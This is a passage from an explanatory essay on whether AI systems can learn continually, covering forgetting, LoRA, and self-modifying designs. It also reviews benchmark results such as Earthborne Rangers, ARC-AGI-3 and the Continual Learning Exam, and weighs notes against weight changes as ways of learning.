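Two weights are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a network's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights to 0.5. Task B is to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on B alone lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of A and B finds them. The network forgot A only because it was trained on B afterwards without any examples of A, not because it was too small to learn both.

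Developers use the same remedy on large models, mixing old training data with the new. This works better for occasional updates than for learning from each day's work, because someone has to keep the old data, choose the mixture and pay for the training.

### Workarounds and new designs

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's context, the text it can take in at once. A context long enough to hold the whole store makes the search unnecessary. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 25 novels. But the standard language model design compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

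Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights and freezes the original ones. If *W* is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

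Google researchers have proposed designs in which some weights change during use. Titans (December 2024) pairs a frozen main model with a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes Hope, a model in which some layers change quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Hope did better than standard models on several tests of language and memory, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the roboticist Chris Paxton thought it was far from usable on anything but toy tasks. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the design to images.

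Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. He thought the idea was already around and that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. People still have to supply neatly packaged data and decide which parts of the model should update and when. If several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Liu thinks human-level learning requires a system that gathers its own data from new experiences, works out what problem it faces and keeps its old knowledge. Google's tests measured forgetting, but not whether Hope could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that his method was enough.

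A result from November 2026 partly answers one of Liu's objections, because the model itself chose what to change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a way to test changes. They blocked all ordinary training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

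This is further from continual learning than it sounds. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and the task was to reduce such failures. The gain therefore came at least partly from fixing a fault, and there was little sign that the model had learned anything new. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether a long series of edits would build on one another or cause forgetting. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check, the model submitted no edit.

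### Practising a board game

Epoch AI uses the board game Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives, to test how well models learn from notes. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The section used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play once.

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game 30 times and could take notes, but did not improve. One experienced player had scored 20.

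The models played carelessly. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, while random play gets about 5. The models also tried few of the possible decks. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were only part of the problem, and the models also made poor use of good notes. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

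A model can score high without learning anything if it plays well from the start, so in late July Epoch AI introduced a learning score, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In one run the model plays ten times, and its result is the better of the last two plays. In a separate run it plays only twice, knowing that both plays count, and its result is the better of the two. The learning score is the first result minus the second, so a model with results of 13 objectives in the ten-play run and 8 in the two-play run would have a learning score of 5. Taking the better of two plays in both runs keeps luck from favouring the longer one.

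Epoch also recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and 13 finished. They used nearly the same text interface as the models and earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best person completed all 21 objectives. Epoch calculated their learning scores by subtracting their scores on the first two plays from those on the last two. This may overstate how much people learned, because they knew the early plays did not count. Thirteen acquaintances with varied gaming experience are a rough guide to human ability, but a much better one than the single expert used in July.

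In September GPT-6 Astra scored above the median person, partly because one powerful card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Astra used the card to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the same card, so the strategy was legitimate, and noticing it was arguably good play. Epoch banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure broader learning. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully, and several of them scored about the same after the ban.

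In July, learning scores were zero or negative, but by October practice was helping. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch hired, reviewed the first version of the test at the end of July. It praised the game as a test of play and wrote that the benchmark "may measure continual learning", but said the benchmark was weaker because it failed to bring out what the models could do. The models could carry lessons forward only through notes and compaction, an automatic summary made when the context fills up. The auditor suggested switching each off in turn to measure its effect, making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more plays.

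Epoch replied that its two-play runs roughly served the first purpose, because models have little to note or summarise in short runs. It declined to warn models about compaction or force them to tidy their notes, because coping without such help is part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried runs of 18 plays but dropped them because the extra plays cost a lot and had little effect. Epoch accepted that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

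The auditor's concern about the setup was reasonable. Changing only when compaction happens raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most of the October models gained from practice.

### Keeping the reasoning between steps

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs.

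ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. In the other, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and summarises long sessions. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works on a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between steps |
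|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions at maximum effort than the median person on 96% of levels. Raising the effort level also no longer made much difference. This suggests that in the standard setup Astra was using much of its extra effort to recover what it had already worked out.

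The second setup kept the same weights and added a form of memory, which raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. One could say that it supplied a missing component. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard setup, where the model has all the information it needs and can write down whatever it likes.

The other view is that the second setup corrected an unfair test, since human players don't have to forget every unwritten thought between moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the changes better match real use and did not specifically target this test. This view is the better one for judging whether Astra can learn a new game while playing it, because the ability was already there and the standard setup hid most of it. Ordinary instruments had similarly hidden the clarity of silica that was already on sale.

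Neither reading settles whether AI has continual learning, because ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model carries lessons from one game to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) classes it as a measure of learning within one environment. Astra's result is strong evidence of quick learning, but we can infer little from it about whether that learning lasts.

### Carrying lessons from one task to the next

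Several newer tests measure whether experience on one task helps with later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranged tasks in coding, research and language so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later. This made it easier to tell good memory designs from bad ones. On ordinary sequences of tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse.

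More elaborate memory is not necessarily better. In tests across six fields, including software and disease forecasting, *Continual Learning Bench* found that leaving past work in the context beat systems built to manage memory. Agents often inferred too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained as much from experience with plain context as it did inside Claude Code, a more elaborate agent program. Plain context also cost about a fifth less to run. The models tested were from the spring, so newer ones may use memory systems better.

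Notes can also cause their own kind of interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave an agent 12 rounds of code repair and let it store skills as it went. A skill that helped with one family of problems could lower overall performance if the agent also retrieved it for other families. The agent lost nothing permanently, because its weights had not changed, and limiting where it used each skill prevented the drop in performance.

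*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest recent comparison of agents with and without earlier experience. It tested five agents on short machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from earlier problems, and another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents.

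Experience therefore saved time but didn't reliably produce better work. Saving time is still valuable, and experience might have mattered more on longer problems. Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once, so the small differences at the deadline could be due to chance.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary jobs. Its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, each have five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents keep notes, but their weights stay frozen. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try.

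Those figures alone can't show that the agent failed to learn, although they suggest it. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks and pass 46% of all assignments, which is very close to the actual result. The agent learned little that helped if later assignments are no harder than earlier ones, but it may have learned enough to keep up if they are harder. Giving the same later assignments to a copy of the agent without its notes would help distinguish these possibilities.

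### The six signs

The table shows how each way of learning scores on the six signs of nearness from the record of past forecasts, using the same rough scoring as before.

| Sign | Changing the weights | Keeping notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed target figure | Absent (0) | Absent (0) |
| Known limit, better than the target | Disputed (½) | Absent (0) |
| Sample that performs well enough | Absent (0) | Disputed (½) |
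| Explanation of earlier failures | Present (1) | Disputed (½) |
| Steady measured progress | Absent (0) | Disputed (½) |
| Several groups, different methods | Present (1) | Present (1) |
| **Total** | **2½** | **2½** |

There is no agreed target. Each benchmark has its own scale, and no one has shown what score on any of them would mean a system could learn a job.

The human brain suggests that a system can learn a great deal by changing its connections, but researchers have not calculated how much a language model could learn this way before it started to forget. Nobody knows how much of a skill can be written down in notes, either.

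Opus 5.5's gain at Earthborne Rangers is a partial example of learning from notes. Hope and the self-editing model have shown less, since neither has learned a job or even a long game by changing its weights.

Researchers have understood for decades why neural networks forget, but that has not been enough to cure forgetting in large models. The failures of notes are easy to see but harder to explain. Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, but the July models also played badly when given an expert's advice, so bad notes may not be the whole explanation.

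Learning scores rose from about zero to between two and five objectives in roughly three months. That is fast, but the measurements come from one research group and cover only one game. There is no comparable series of measurements for changes to weights.

The last sign is the strongest. Google, Oak Lab (Sutton and Javed's company), and university groups are working on models that keep learning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI build memory into their agents. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets the model keep notes through a long coding job and search its earlier work for details missing from the notes.

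The safe anode for lithium batteries also scored 2½ in 1980, five years before it arrived, but technologies that looked promising and came late scored higher, so the total is a weak guide to the arrival date. The lack of a full sample is more informative, and a forecaster who requires one would not yet call continual learning near.

Some insiders expected it sooner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the published results fall short of that, unless modest gains from notes are enough.

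### The component, or a substitute for it?

Defining continual learning as lasting improvement from experience leaves open where a system stores the improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the choice explicit by describing a system as its weights *θ* and a stored state *s*, both of which experience *e* can change:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

An agent that only takes notes is still learning, though it changes *s* and leaves *θ* alone. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues likewise count learning within the context, memory features and changes to weights as learning. An employer who wants a better worker next month has little reason to care which of these produced the improvement. Notes also have the practical advantage that people can read, correct and delete them, and the tested model stays the same.

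Notes are arguably a substitute for learning from experience, because a model has to find and reread them every time and starts with the same underlying skill. A person who has read excellent notes on playing the violin still can't play it. The July models had a similar problem with the strategy guide. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage separately.

On that definition, though, the gains at Earthborne Rangers are a small amount of the missing component. The models improved through experience, and the improvement lasted until the plays that counted. But they have not shown enough of this kind of learning. Ten plays of one game take a person 20 to 40 hours, while a new employee may keep improving for years and use the same lessons in the next job.

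The most useful evidence would be a curve showing how performance changes with experience. If a model with notes keeps improving over hundreds of hours, its frozen weights will matter very little. If the curve flattens early, better notes may only delay the need for weights that change. Epoch's 18-play runs showed little gain over ten plays, which suggests flattening, but Epoch stopped them in September, before the largest learning scores appeared.
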